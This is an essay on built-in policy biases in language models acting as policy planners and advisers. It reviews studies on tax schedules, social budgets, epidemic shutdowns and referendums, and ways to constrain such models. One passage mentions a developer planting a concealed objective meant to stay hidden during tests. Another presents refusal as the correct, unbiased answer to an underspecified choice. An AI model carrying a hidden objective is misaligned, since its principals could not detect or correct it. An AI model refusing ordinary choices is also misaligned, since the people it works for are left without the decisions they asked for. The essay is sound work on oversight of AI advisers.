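# Constraining the built-in policy biases of AI planners and advisers

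## What an AI policy planner is and what it means to constrain one

An AI policy planner is a language model whose output sets a public policy, such as a tax schedule, a budget or the extent of business closures during an epidemic. So far, researchers have built planners mostly in simulations. A policy adviser is a language model that drafts, ranks or recommends policies for a person who then decides. Both act for a principal, the person or body whose goals they are supposed to serve, such as a finance ministry or a city council.

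A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers first pretrain it, using an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model predicts a very large body of existing text well. In post-training, they train it further on example answers and on ratings of its output, so that it follows instructions and holds a conversation. Usually nobody decides at either stage how the model should weigh unemployment against inflation, but the finished model will still answer when a user asks it to choose between them.

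Two epidemic systems illustrate the difference between an adviser and a planner. *EpiWorld* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes an adviser, in which a model proposes health measures, a learned simulator projects their effects, and public-health officials make the final decision. *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan, 2026) describes a planner. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, is instructed to act as mayor of a city of one million, where a standard mathematical model simulates the spread of an infection. Every simulated week from week 6 to the end of the year, GPT-5 nano receives last week's case figure, the current shutdown level and five remembered weeks, which the program picks at random with a preference for recent ones. It returns a shutdown level between 0 and 100 per cent, two forecasts of next week's cases (with no shutdown and with the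 chosen one) and a sentence or two of reasoning. The simulation applies the chosen shutdown level immediately, without human review.

The percentage the mayor picks can determine whether the early epidemic grows or shrinks. With the parameters that Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan chose, each infected person at first infects two others on average, and a full shutdown cuts transmission by 80 per cent. The shutdown level therefore has to exceed 62.5 per cent before the early epidemic starts to shrink, unless people become cautious of their own accord. The instructions tell the model to balance public health with economic stability, to keep the city open by default, and to restrict business only when case numbers "clearly justify" it. They do not state how many infections justify a week of closed restaurants, so the model has to decide that itself.

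### Built-in policy bias and its lookalikes

A built-in policy bias is a model's stable tendency to favour some policy outcomes over others without being asked to by its principal. A pattern in the model's choices is enough, whether or not the model wants anything, but the pattern must go beyond the instructions. If a simulated mayor keeps the city open because the prompt tells it to, it is following instructions, and the choice is not evidence of a built-in bias.

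A tendency that is stable on one kind of question can disappear on another. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave 66 models two Swiss tests. On Smartvote, a questionnaire that matches voters to parties, the models agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens. On proposals from national referendums, their agreement shifted to the centre and the liberal FDP. A political questionnaire is therefore weak evidence about what a model will do with a budget. To count as stable, a tendency has to recur across repeated runs and rewordings of the kind of decision the principal is delegating.

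Factual error is the easiest thing to mistake for such a bias. A planner that underestimates how fast infections multiply will order too few closures, even if it weighs illness against income exactly as the principal would. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan added one paragraph to the prompt explaining how infections lead to more infections, and cumulative cases over the year fell by about a third. The paragraph contained no new weights for health and money, so much of the original planner's leniency probably came from misunderstanding epidemics (though a text about what shutdowns achieve may also make a model more likely to use them). Their prompt may also cause errors by presenting a daily average of cases as the weekly total, next to a reminder that flu causes 700 cases a week. A model that compares the two will think the epidemic is a seventh of its real size.

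Factual errors can also lean in one political direction, which makes them harder to tell from differences in values. The distinction matters because better evidence can correct a model's wrong belief about the minimum wage, but it won't fix the model's priorities if the principal doesn't share them. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 models to predict 1,056 published findings on whether an economic change raised or lowered some outcome. The team chose these from a set of 10,490 because supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different answers. Seventeen models were more accurate when the published finding matched the interventionist expectation. The average gap was 8.5 percentage points for closed models and 14.2 for open ones, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 leaned slightly the other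 way. Part of the gap may come from the test itself, since 58 per cent of the findings that matched either expectation matched the interventionist one, and a model that guesses the more common answer will look biased. In two Qwen models that the team could examine before and after post-training, the gap grew from 11.5 to 16.4 points in one and from 9.9 to 20.3 in the other.

Language models also vary at random. They usually draw their words partly by chance, so the same prompt can yield a 20 per cent shutdown on one run and 40 on the next. Averaging many runs cancels this variation but leaves any bias the runs share. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan tested averaging by calling the model ten times each week and using the mean answer as policy. Without the explanatory paragraph, the averaged planner imposed weaker restrictions than the single one, and infections rose by about a third in the version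 of the city where nobody takes precautions unprompted. They suggest that one lax answer can drag down the whole average, but this explanation seems weak, since a single zero among ten answers lowers the mean by only about a tenth. They also mention inertia, which fits better because the strongest predictor of each week's shutdown was the previous week's.

A built-in bias is one that training leaves in a model without anyone having intended it. It differs from flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, where a model's advice changes with the user's views. A sycophantic model might recommend higher taxes to a socialist and lower taxes to a libertarian, and an experimenter can expose this by changing the user's stated views. A built-in bias stays the same when those views change. It also differs from an objective that a developer deliberately plants and conceals, which is a particular danger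 for governments. The resulting policies might look just like those of a biased model, but someone chose the objective and may have arranged for it to stay hidden during ordinary tests.

### A hard case: two tax schedules

Suppose a finance ministry asks a model to choose between two income-tax schedules that differ only in the top rate, which is 73 per cent in one and 42.5 per cent in the other. The model recommends the more progressive schedule, with the 73 per cent rate, but the ministry's staff favour the other. The model may have mispredicted the effects of the tax, or it may have weighed them differently than the staff did.

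The recommendation alone cannot settle this, and a formula that Diamond and Saez (2011), in *The Case for a Progressive Tax*, use makes it clear why. Raise the top rate a little. The government collects more from every dollar above the threshold. Against this stands the loss to the people who pay: let g be the value to society of an extra dollar in a top earner's hands, compared with a dollar of public revenue. The net gain per dollar collected is then 1 − g. At the same time top earners report less income, because they work less or find ways to avoid the tax. The elasticity e measures this response, as the percentage fall in reported income when the share they keep of each extra dollar falls by 1 per cent. The best rate, τ, is the one at which a further small rise would lose as much through this response as it gains:

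τ = (1 − g) / (1 − g + a × e)

The number a describes how quickly top incomes thin out, and is about 1.5 in the United States. The elasticity e is a matter of fact, even if it is hard to measure. The number g is a value weight, a measure of how much one goal counts when goals conflict.

With e at 0.25, which Diamond and Saez call a mid-range estimate, and g at zero, the formula gives 73 per cent. One simple way to get 42.5 per cent instead is to keep g at zero and believe that e is 0.9, far above most estimates. Another is to accept 0.25 for e and set g at 0.72, so that a dollar for a very rich person counts almost three-quarters as much as a dollar of revenue. Combining an e of 0.5 with a g of about 0.45 gives nearly the same rate. The same disagreement over a tax rate can therefore be about facts, values, or both.

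To find out, the ministry has to fix one of the two and ask again. If it states as a premise that e is 0.9 and the model switches to 42.5, the disagreement was about effects. If it states that e is 0.25 and g is 0.72, and the model can do the arithmetic but still recommends 73, the model is applying a weight that the ministry has rejected. If this recurs, it is a built-in bias. The common case is more awkward because the ministry never stated a g. Any choice between the schedules then implies some range for g, and the model's tendency determines that range.

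*Left Leaning Models* (2025), one of several indications that models have such biases, fixes the facts by giving a model economic policies together with their predicted effects on growth, unemployment, inequality and other outcomes. It varies those effects across 640 scenarios. Since the effects are part of the question, differences in the model's scores mostly reflect the weights it gives to each outcome, though it could still discount a prediction it has been trained to find implausible. Economists use a related method on governments. In *Political preferences for redistribution in Sweden*, Bastani and Lundberg (2017) worked backwards from four decades of Swedish tax policy to the weights it implied for different income groups. To do so, they first had to assume how strongly policymakers thought people respond to taxes.

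Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998), in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, surveyed specialists at 40 leading research universities and found that their policy positions followed their values more closely than their estimates of the relevant quantities. Whether this holds for language models is an open question, and values and estimates are not always easy to separate. Diamond and Saez cite one study that puts e for top earners at 0.57 or 0.17, depending on whether income is counted after or before deductions. With g at zero, those two figures give top rates of about 54 and 80 per cent. A model that regularly chooses whichever estimate supports more redistribution, or less, has a value bias that looks like a factual judgement and can't be detected from a single answer.

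### The planner's choice as V and S

All of these cases fit a simple formal description. Let S be the permitted set, the policies that the planner may choose once all limits apply, and let V be a ranking of policies by how good their expected results are. The planner picks the policy in S that ranks highest on V. V combines a forecast of what each policy would do with an objective, the rule that ranks the outcomes. When the objective adds up the welfare of many people, economists call it a social welfare function. Built-in bias means that the planner's V contains weights that are not the principal's. Real models' choices vary from run to run and need not fit any consistent ranking, but the description still shows where a constraint can act. A constraint is any arrangement, inside or outside the model, meant to stop the model's built-in bias from deciding the outcome.

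People can supply V. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) had a small Llama model set tax rates for up to 100 simulated workers and told it to maximise a social welfare function that the researchers chose, the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by that worker's pre-tax income. A unit of utility therefore counts ten times as much for a worker who earns $20,000 as for one who earns $200,000. That is a strong value judgement, but the researchers made it themselves and anyone can read it. Developers can instead alter the V that the model already has through instructions, retraining or activation steering, which changes the model's internal activity while it runs, without retraining it.

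Limits on the planner shrink S, the set of permitted policies. Karten and colleagues, for example, bounded the tax rates and let the planner move each bracket by at most 20 points at a time. The planner's discretion is the choice left to it within S. Suppose a city council allows the epidemic planner only shutdown levels between 20 and 60 per cent. A model that leans towards keeping businesses open will pick 20, and each early case will lead to about 1.7 more. A model that leans towards suppression will pick 60, and the figure will be just over 1. The limit has removed the extremes, but the model's lean still decides how fast the epidemic grows. The council has also, perhaps without noticing, ruled out every level high enough to make the early epidemic shrink. The number of policies in S is a poor guide to discretion, because a thousand tax schedules that differ by a few dollars leave the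 planner less choice than two schedules that are far apart.

A limit also has to be enforced. Memon and colleagues compute an "admissible action envelope" from public-health protocols at each step. In 2,640 decisions on American data, the envelope never allowed a full stay-at-home order. Only 59 per cent of the model's proposals fell inside it. Most of the others kept masking and testing in place after the envelope had narrowed, a mild departure, but about 2 per cent of all proposals were unsafe enough to be sent to a person for approval. That may be acceptable in an adviser, but a planner with the same envelope would need a mechanism that blocks proposals outside it.

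Two kinds of constraint change neither V nor S. In the first, a human or machine reviewer can check the policy after the planner has picked it. This review may use an evidence gate, a rule that lets the reviewer replace a plan only after proving that the plan breaks a stated requirement. In the second, a person makes the decision and the planner becomes an adviser. The model's V then influences the decision through which options the model lists and how it describes them.

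### Two tests for any constraint

If the constraint works, replacing the model with one that has different preferences should leave the outcome the same, or nearly so, as long as the principal's objective stays fixed. Swapping models this way tests the whole arrangement, and the tester only needs to know that the two models' preferences differ, not what they are.

Swapping one model for another tests a constraint only if the two models have different policy leanings. The 66 models in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* varied less on the main political dimension of the Smartvote answers than the members of most single parties. Replacing one commercial model with another may therefore change almost nothing, and a constraint could pass the test even if it had no effect. A serious test needs models that differ on purpose, such as copies of one model that researchers have trained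 towards opposite policies. Such copies should also be about equally skilled, which is another advantage.

The results in *EpiWorld* show why equal skill matters. Memon and colleagues ran six models through their system with the same goal and scored them by hospitalisations in a simulated epidemic. With the base models, the worst result was 1.6 times the best. Adding the full set of tools and lessons lowered hospitalisations for every model, but the ratio rose to 2. GPT-5 did worst and Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller and older model, did best, which we would not expect from skill alone. GPT-5 may have had a stronger bias against restricting people's lives, or it may have handled this task badly, and the experiment was not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

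The other test measures how much useful judgement the constraint destroys. A council that fixes the shutdown at 40 per cent all year passes the swap test perfectly, since every model gives the same result, but it no longer has any use for a model. Memon and colleagues provide a rough estimate of this loss. They replaced the language model with a fixed rule that scaled the measures to the severity of the outbreak, chose from the same library and was equally strict overall. The rule achieved only about three-fifths of the base model's reduction in hospitalisations, and they attribute the difference to the model's better timing and targeting. The figure comes from a simulator and counts only hospitalisations. The loss should be judged against the principal's own objective, so a principal who also cares about schools and small businesses would have to include them before deciding whether the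 rule's predictability justified the loss.

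## Which policy preferences models show when nobody specifies any

### Scores for economic policies

The 2025 experiment in *Left Leaning Models* ran mostly on GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model. The prompt told the model that it was a minister or central-bank governor and described one of five policies: a fiscal stimulus, an interest-rate decision, a trade liberalisation, a tax reform or a regulatory reform. It then gave staff projections of the policy's effects on seven outcomes. Each projection took either a higher or a lower value, which makes 128 combinations per policy. GPT-4o-mini scored every combination 100 times, from 0 (reject) to 100 (adopt), without giving reasons. In this design, which social scientists call a conjoint experiment, the outcomes vary independently, so a regression can estimate how many points each one adds or subtracts.

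Across all five policies, high unemployment lowered the score by 15.9 points, environmental harm by 14.5, higher inequality by 14.3, a higher risk of bank stress by 12.7, high public debt by 9.0 and high inflation by 7.1. Faster growth raised it by only 2.9. Suppose a cabinet compares two otherwise identical packages. One adds 2 percentage points to growth and raises the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, by 2 points. The other adds half a percentage point to growth and lowers the Gini by 2 points. The second scores about 11 points higher. Many finance ministers would agree with that ranking, but the prompt contained no instruction to rank the packages that way.

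The ranking depends partly on the gap between the two values the experiment used for each outcome. The gap was 1.5 percentage points for growth and 3 for inflation. Each percentage point of growth added about 2.0 points and each percentage point of inflation subtracted about 2.4, so the model weighted the two about equally. The experiment described environmental harm and bank stress without numbers, which left their severity to the model's interpretation. A ministry therefore can't use these results to work out how much growth the model would generally trade for less pollution.

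The weights also changed with the policy, so even this one model, in one experiment, had no single set of weights. High inflation subtracted 12.9 points when the model played a central-bank governor and 5.9 when it judged a fiscal stimulus, a difference that makes economic sense.

When the stimulus scenario was repeated on GPT-4o, two Claude models and Gemini 2.0 Flash, unemployment had the largest effect in all four. The models agreed less on trade-offs, although *Left Leaning Models* calls the results remarkably consistent. By the estimated weights, Claude Sonnet 3.5 would score a stimulus that keeps unemployment low but raises both inequality and pollution about 21 points higher than one that does the reverse, while Gemini would score it about 10 points lower.

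### Two social budgets

Dividing a fixed budget forces a model to choose between policies, whereas on a rating scale it could approve all of them. In April 2026, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (*Social Policy of Large Language Models*, 2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 divide the social budgets of Spain ($390 billion) and Germany ($1.2 trillion). Each model divided each budget six times, for a total of 48 allocations. The prompt listed 72 budget lines in twelve spending areas and described the country's main problems, but set no priorities.

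Pensions and older people received an average of 15.3 per cent of the Spanish budget and 14.1 per cent of the German one. The paper puts the real share at 40 to 45 per cent, using approximate OECD and Eurostat figures. Housing received more than four times its real share, and employment about twice its real share.

The averages hide large differences between models. For Spain, Claude gave pensions 25.6 per cent and GPT-4o gave them 7.9, a gap worth $69 billion. Claude's six answers all lay between about 24 and 26 per cent, so chance explains little of the gap. The reported significance tests are less convincing than they look. Their statistics are too large for 24 allocations per country, so the tests must have counted each budget line separately, even though the lines within one allocation depend on each other. GPT-4o and DeepSeek each divided the money in nearly the same way for both countries,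 while Claude gave less to pensions and more to health for Germany than for Spain.

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán think the models reflect public debate, in which housing and youth unemployment get more attention than pensions. That may be right, but their prompt told the models that Spain had a housing crisis and youth unemployment of about 28 per cent. A model that funds both generously may just be responding to the prompt. But the prompt also mentioned rapid ageing, and the models still gave pensions little funding.

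### How much of the pension gap is a preference

Some of the gap arises because the two budgets cover different areas. The real shares cover pensions, health, family, unemployment, disability and housing, which together take up more than 90 per cent of the reference budget. The models' list also included education, justice, the environment, migration and three other areas for which the reference has no figure. The models put about 40 per cent of the money in those extra areas, which left smaller shares for pensions and the other areas in the reference. For a fairer comparison, the table includes only the five areas that appear in both budgets and gives each as a share of their total. It uses the models' average allocations and the midpoints of the reference ranges. It also shows what each area would get if a model split the money evenly over the 72 lines.

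| Area | Models (%) | Reference (%) | Even split over 72 lines (%) | Models, five areas only (%) | Reference, five areas only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 15.3 | 42.5 | 6.9 | 26 | 49 |
| Health | 18.6 | 27.5 | 15.3 | 31 | 32 |
| Employment | 11.2 | 5.5 | 9.7 | 19 | 6 |
| Housing | 8.7 | 2 | 9.7 | 15 | 2 |
| Family and children | 5.9 | 9 | 8.3 | 10 | 10 |

The gaps in health and family spending disappear. The pension shortfall shrinks from a factor of almost three to about two, while the surplus for housing and employment grows. The models still moved money from pensions to housing and jobs, but this is a narrower result than the headline one.

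Real spending isn't a neutral standard either. Pension budgets reflect the number of old people, their voting power, and decades of promises to people who paid contributions. A government that cut pensions from 42 per cent of the budget to 15 would break many of those promises. The prompt didn't mention the promises, and a model asked for a budget may design one from scratch. Someone who thinks today's welfare states spend too much on the old would say the models had corrected a bias.

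An even split is another possible standard, and the models may be drifting towards it. Split evenly, twelve areas would get 8.3 per cent each. GPT-4o gave pensions 7.9 per cent in Spain and 8.0 in Germany, and the average for housing was 8.7 in Spain and 8.2 in Germany. People who divide money over a list also drift towards equal shares, which psychologists call partition dependence. Over the 72 lines, the models gave pensions 15.3 per cent, which is more than double an even split but about a third of the other standard.

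Other evidence makes a list effect plausible. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments with stated returns and risks. All twelve were averse to risk, and their rankings were fairly stable. But the strength of a preference between two investments could change when the researchers moved an option to another place in the menu or added a third that was plainly worse. This instability rarely affects a simple choice, because the preferred option usually still ranks first, but it could affect budget shares, which reflect how strong each preference is.

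The list can't explain all of the allocations. Pensions and migration each had five lines, so an even split across the lines would give them equal shares, yet in Spain the models gave pensions 15.3 per cent and migration 2.1. Claude gave justice 1.1 per cent, compared with 5.6 under an even split. Perhaps the models start from roughly equal shares and adjust them to reflect factual information or policy preferences, with GPT-4o adjusting least.

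A better experiment could separate these causes by varying the number of lines in the list. One version would split spending on older people into ten lines and another into two, with the money, the country and its problems unchanged. If the total for older people rises and falls with the number of lines, the way the list is divided is causing the result. If the total stays near 15 per cent, it reflects either the models' preference for that share or their estimate of what is normal.

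To tell whether a model has a policy preference or is ignorant of real budgets, the experimenter has to supply facts. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán propose adding the OECD figures to the prompt. If a model then raises pensions to 40 per cent, it may have been ignorant of real budgets before, or it may be copying the number in the prompt. Some runs should therefore include a false figure, say 25 per cent, to measure the copying. Another test would drop the list and ask the model whether to move $1 billion from pensions to housing in the existing budget, given a forecast of the effects on pensioner poverty and rents. A model that keeps making such transfers under several wordings, and refuses them in the other direction, has a preference about the outcomes.

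### The lean changes with the task

Low unemployment and low inequality are traditional concerns of the left, and most questionnaires also place language models left of centre. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, models lost much of that lean when they voted on laws instead of answering a questionnaire. Nine leading models received the official summaries of 48 Swiss referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026, with instructions to answer yes or no to each. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost every question in the main version, leaving eight models. Compared with the questionnaire, agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 percentage points and with the Greens by 33, but with the liberal FDP by only 6. Part of the general fall comes from replacing a four-point scale with yes or no. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict which side it took in the referendums,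 although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

Two of the eight models voted against most changes, whatever their political direction. Grok 4.20 voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects nearly every proposal will seem to have moved away from them.

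That can't account for the other six, which answered yes about half the time. One possible reason is that models repeat results from their training data. GPT-5.4 matched the actual result in 47 of 48 referendums, and its training data may have covered many of them. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* argues that remembered results could not produce the shift towards the centre. This is doubtful, because the parties nearest the middle tend to be on the winning side, so a model that repeated the results would look centrist. Models matched the results about as often for votes held after their release, which is evidence against memory, but that check covers only a handful of votes per model.

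In American rulemaking, models seem to lean against organised labour. Before issuing a regulation, a US federal agency publishes a draft and invites public comments. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million such comments and asked five models how 558 draft rules should change. Another model then compared each suggestion with the real comments and, where a suggestion and a comment addressed the same point, recorded whether they took the same side.

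GPT-4o-mini agreed with government commenters 68 per cent of the time and with labour unions 38 per cent of the time. It was also the model that marked economic policies down most heavily for unemployment. Four of the five models agreed least with labour unions, though GPT-5 agreed with them only seven percentage points less often than with industry, the group it agreed with most. The fifth, the smallest Llama model, agreed least with expert organisations.

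Unions may just hold unpopular views. Spangher and colleagues report that human commenters also agree with labour less than with any other group, but that the models show this pattern more strongly. The human figure seems to rest on little data, since their summary of human agreement names advocacy groups as the lowest and leaves out groups with fewer than ten comparisons, probably including labour.

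Spangher and colleagues also suspect that the legal language of a draft rule leads a model to argue as lawyers and officials do. They did not test this explanation, which has little to do with views about unions. About three-quarters of the unions' points concern safety, against 6 per cent of the models'. The models mostly discuss procedure, which made up 60 per cent of GPT-5-mini's points and 16 per cent of the human ones. If the explanation is right, much of the lean comes from the document in the prompt, and the same model could side with labour more often if the prompt instead contained a newspaper article about the same rule.

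*Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (Yan, Dai and Nie, 2025) describes a simulated referendum on local transport, with one model-run voter for each of Chicago's 77 community areas. The voters chose among 27 packages, each combining a bus fare, a fee for drivers and a sales tax of 0.5, 1 or 1.5 per cent to pay for buses. A conventional transport model had already calculated how each package would affect travellers. The package with the highest total welfare had a $0.75 fare, a $0.50 driver fee and a 1.5 per cent tax. With GPT-4o as the voters, the winner in all ten rounds had the same fare and driver fee but a 1 per cent tax. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a package with a 0.5 per cent tax won six of the ten rounds.

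Yan and colleagues describe this as a stronger aversion to taxation than the benchmark supports, but there are other possible explanations. Chicago's tax in the simulation was already 1 per cent, so GPT-4o may have been favouring the status quo. Each voter was told to serve its own community and to consider disposable income, money left for non-essentials and access to destinations, and the first two both concern how much money people have left. The voters also saw only travel times and trip costs, not the welfare figures that define the optimum, so they could easily have underestimated the city-wide benefit of better-funded buses.

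A model could look left-wing in one of these studies and right-wing in another while ranking outcomes consistently, because "left" and "right" are crude labels. One person could worry about unemployment, reject many Swiss initiatives, dislike a sales tax and disagree with unions about a safety rule without contradiction. Tests that change something irrelevant but keep the decision the same give better evidence of instability. In the Swiss referendums, Mistral gave the same answer in all four national languages on only half the proposals, while GPT-5.4 did so on 98 per cent.

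### Measuring a bias without a neutral baseline

These measurements all compare the models with a standard, such as existing budgets, party recommendations, public comments or a calculated optimum, and choosing that standard already involves a view about policy. Experts, an obvious alternative standard, also disagree with each other. For *What Would an LLM Do?*, Le Coz, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked two experts in each of Barcelona, Johannesburg and South Bend, Indiana, to rank four policies against homelessness in each of ten local scenarios. The two South Bend experts agreed on the best policy in 2 of the 10 cases, about what random choice would give, while GPT-4.1 agreed with them in 50 per cent of cases on average. In the other cities, it matched the experts about as often as they matched each other.

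By that count GPT-4.1 has no detectable bias, yet its choices still had a pattern. It tended to pick policies that protect life, health and physical safety. The experts more often chose policies that help people plan their own lives or belong to a community. For people living in their cars in South Bend, GPT-4.1 preferred a monitored car park and the expert preferred grants to convert buildings into housing. Agreement rates miss this kind of difference because they count how often two judges differ and ignore what they differ about. (GPT-4.1 also wrote most of the scenarios and options, so it had already influenced what the experts could choose.)

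Le Coz and colleagues then simulated the effects for three Barcelona scenarios in which the model and the expert disagreed. The model's policies did slightly better overall. In two of the three scenarios, the expert's choice reduced people's sense of belonging while the model's raised it, which is surprising for experts who care about community. This result probably shouldn't count for much, because another language model, DeepSeek-R1, determined how each policy would change the simulated people's behaviour.

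The principal's own goals can serve as the standard only if the principal has stated them. If it hasn't, swapping models or varying the question given to one model can still show whether the model's own tendencies are deciding the outcome. For example, Claude's and GPT-4o's pension budgets differed by $69 billion, so the choice of supplier would determine a large part of the budget.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gave several models 400 foreign-policy scenarios written by international-relations scholars and varied the country involved. According to CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, all the models recommended escalation in a crisis more often to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China. A fixed lean towards force or restraint would apply to every country, so it can't produce that difference.

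The difference doesn't prove bias, because the United States has more allies and a larger military than the other countries, and a human adviser might also tell it to act differently. CSIS attributes the pattern to training data, but that is a guess. A cleaner test would describe two invented countries with identical forces and interests and change only the names.

The CSIS scenarios also show that a model's preferences can depend on the kind of question, even within a single test. Every model strongly preferred cooperation on questions about diplomacy and alliances. But CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports that in crises, Llama 8B, Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2 chose escalation, while Claude, GPT, Mistral and the larger Llama chose de-escalation. An agency that tested Gemini only on alliances would have missed its preference for escalation in crises.

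Swapping one model for another still can't reveal a preference they all share, and many preferences seem to be shared. All five models in the stimulus scenario reacted most to unemployment, and all four budget models gave pensions far less than their real share. Only a principal who has said what it wants can tell whether a shared preference is a problem.

### Why one fixed correction fails

A ministry can't correct every model by measuring a bias once and subtracting it, because the bias varies by model and country. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest a similar correction when they propose adjusting the models' budgets to the OECD distribution. Suppose the ministry multiplies every pension share by 2.8, the average shortfall in Spain. GPT-4o's 7.9 per cent becomes 22, which is still far too low by the ministry's standard, and Claude's 25.6 per cent becomes 72. A separate factor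 for each model wouldn't work either, because Claude would need about 1.7 for Spain and 2.2 for Germany. If the ministry forced every allocation to match the official shares exactly, it would get back the budget it already has and wouldn't need a model.

Corrections for political lean have the same weakness. If a developer pushed a model to the right until it looked neutral on the Swiss questionnaire, the model might end up right of centre in the referendums. Grok 4.20 rejected 45 of 48 proposals because it leaned against change, and pushing it left or right would not address that. If a labour ministry tried to offset GPT-4o-mini's lean on economic policy by telling it to worry less about unemployment, the model might take the unions' side even less often in rulemaking.

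Telling a model whose interests to represent also had a limited effect. When Spangher and colleagues had models write as seven kinds of commenter, including a labour union, the models changed their stance but kept to procedural and economic arguments. The GPT models' agreement with what unions had actually said changed by only a few points.

New releases make old measurements unreliable too. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* made twelve comparisons of older and newer models on the questionnaire and found six shifts in one political direction and six in the other. The newest models named in any of these studies, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are from early 2026, and the economic scores come from models one or two years older. The numbers are therefore better evidence that biases exist and vary than of how large those biases are in a model a ministry would buy today.

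To correct a bias by measuring it, a principal has to measure the bias in the decision it plans to delegate, using the same model, wording, language and list of options, and measure again when any of these changes. This is feasible for a decision that recurs every week, such as the level of business closures in an epidemic. But a tax reform may come once in a decade, with no series of similar cases from which to estimate a correction. For a decision like that, the principal needs a constraint that works whichever way the model leans.

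## Having people, not the model, set the objective

If a ministry states its own objective, its weights replace the model's in V, and the ministry no longer needs to know which way the model is biased. This works only if the replacement is complete. The objective still has to be applied to a list of policies and forecasts of their effects, and the model often supplies both, so its biases can still affect the result.

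### Why a choice needs weights

The argument for stating an objective is that a planner cannot choose between policies on facts alone. If nobody specifies how to rank them, the model's own tendencies will determine the ranking.

Venugopal (2026), in *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models*, illustrates this with a scholarship. Student A has a grade average of 9.5 and moderate financial need, while student B has 8.7 and severe need. A user asks a model who should get the money. A rule that rewards merit picks A and a rule that rewards need picks B. A mixed rule gives each student a score:

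α × grades + (1 − α) × need

A high α favours student A and a low α favours student B, but the question does not specify α. A model that names a student has therefore used a weight that nobody gave it.

Venugopal turns this into a general conjecture: when a prompt leaves several answers open, no model can always be correct, unbiased and useful at once. The definitions are strict. A correct answer follows logically from the information in the prompt, an unbiased one favours no option without support from that information, and a useful one names a concrete choice. (The title refers to a theorem about databases spread over several machines, which cannot stay both consistent and available when the machines lose contact.)

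The paper contains no experiments, and the conflict follows almost directly from the definitions. If the facts are compatible with either student winning, neither choice follows from them, so no concrete answer can be correct, whether or not it is biased. A refusal is both correct and unbiased. The trilemma is therefore a conflict between naming a student and asserting only what the facts support. This conflict is still enough for the argument about planners, but each step of that argument needs some qualification.

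Facts settle some choices. If one tax schedule produces more jobs and less inequality than another and they are otherwise identical, anyone who values both outcomes will prefer it, however they weight them. The weights matter only for choosing among policies that no alternative beats in this way. With a fixed budget, that is usually most of them, because spending more on pensions leaves less for housing.

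A planner also doesn't strictly need a ranking. It could toss a coin, or keep the present policy unless someone shows a clear reason to change it. But somebody still has to choose the rule, and keeping the present policy favours whoever already benefits from it. In the Swiss referendums, Grok 4.20 behaved much like a planner with such a rule. Venugopal makes the related point that a model that gives a balanced answer, calling both students equally deserving, is also making a claim that the facts don't support.

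A preference can fill the gap, but so can chance or the layout of a list, as perhaps happened in the budget experiments. It is therefore safer to conclude only that something the principal did not choose will decide. A ministry would have nearly as much reason to object to a decision made that way.

When an adviser lacks a criterion for choosing, Venugopal recommends that it ask for one, give conditional answers (A if merit comes first, B if need does) or state the assumption behind its recommendation. A planner that sets a new shutdown level every week can't wait for a reply each time, so its principal has to supply the weights beforehand.

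Setting a number for α may not be enough, because the result also depends on how the model scales each measure. Suppose the scholarship committee sets α at 0.7. One model divides grades by ten and counts moderate need as 0.5 and severe need as 1, so student B wins by 0.909 to 0.815. Another model gives the better student on each measure a 1 and the other a 0, so student A wins by 0.7 to 0.3. Both are ordinary ways of making different units comparable, and Venugopal's formula allows either. The committee would leave the model less discretion if it stated a trade-off in real units, such as how many grade points it would give up to help a student in severe rather than moderate need. A finance ministry could state how much extra inflation it would accept to lower unemployment by one percentage point.

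### Drafting first, weighting afterwards

Suppose a city has three possible employment programmes, and someone has given each one a score out of ten for its effect on jobs and another for its effect on equality. The weights on the two scores add up to 1.

| Programme | Jobs | Equality | Total with jobs weight 0.3 | Total with jobs weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
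| C | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

A planner with a hidden jobs weight of 0.3 picks option B. The responsible official, whose jobs weight is 0.7, wants A and considers B the worst of the three options. Using the official's weight leads to A instead. It is still an open question whether a developer should train that weight into the model or leave the model unchanged and apply the weight to its drafts.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, proves a theorem about this choice for the case where the objective is uncertain. It concerns a model that can give a finite number of answers to a prompt, each with a score on several criteria. The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers turn people's ratings of answers into a numerical reward and adjust the model to produce high-reward answers more often. In a standard mathematical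 description, this changes the probability of each answer as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r / λ)

Here r is the answer's total score under the weights used in training, and a larger λ means training favors high-scoring answers less strongly. When λ is small enough, the model gives the top-scoring answer almost every time.

The alternative is to leave the model unchanged, wait until the principal's weights are known, and then pick the best answer on the list by those weights. Gans assumes that the weights in use may differ from the training weights and that the two have different best answers. Under these assumptions, picking afterwards has the higher expected score if training is strong enough.

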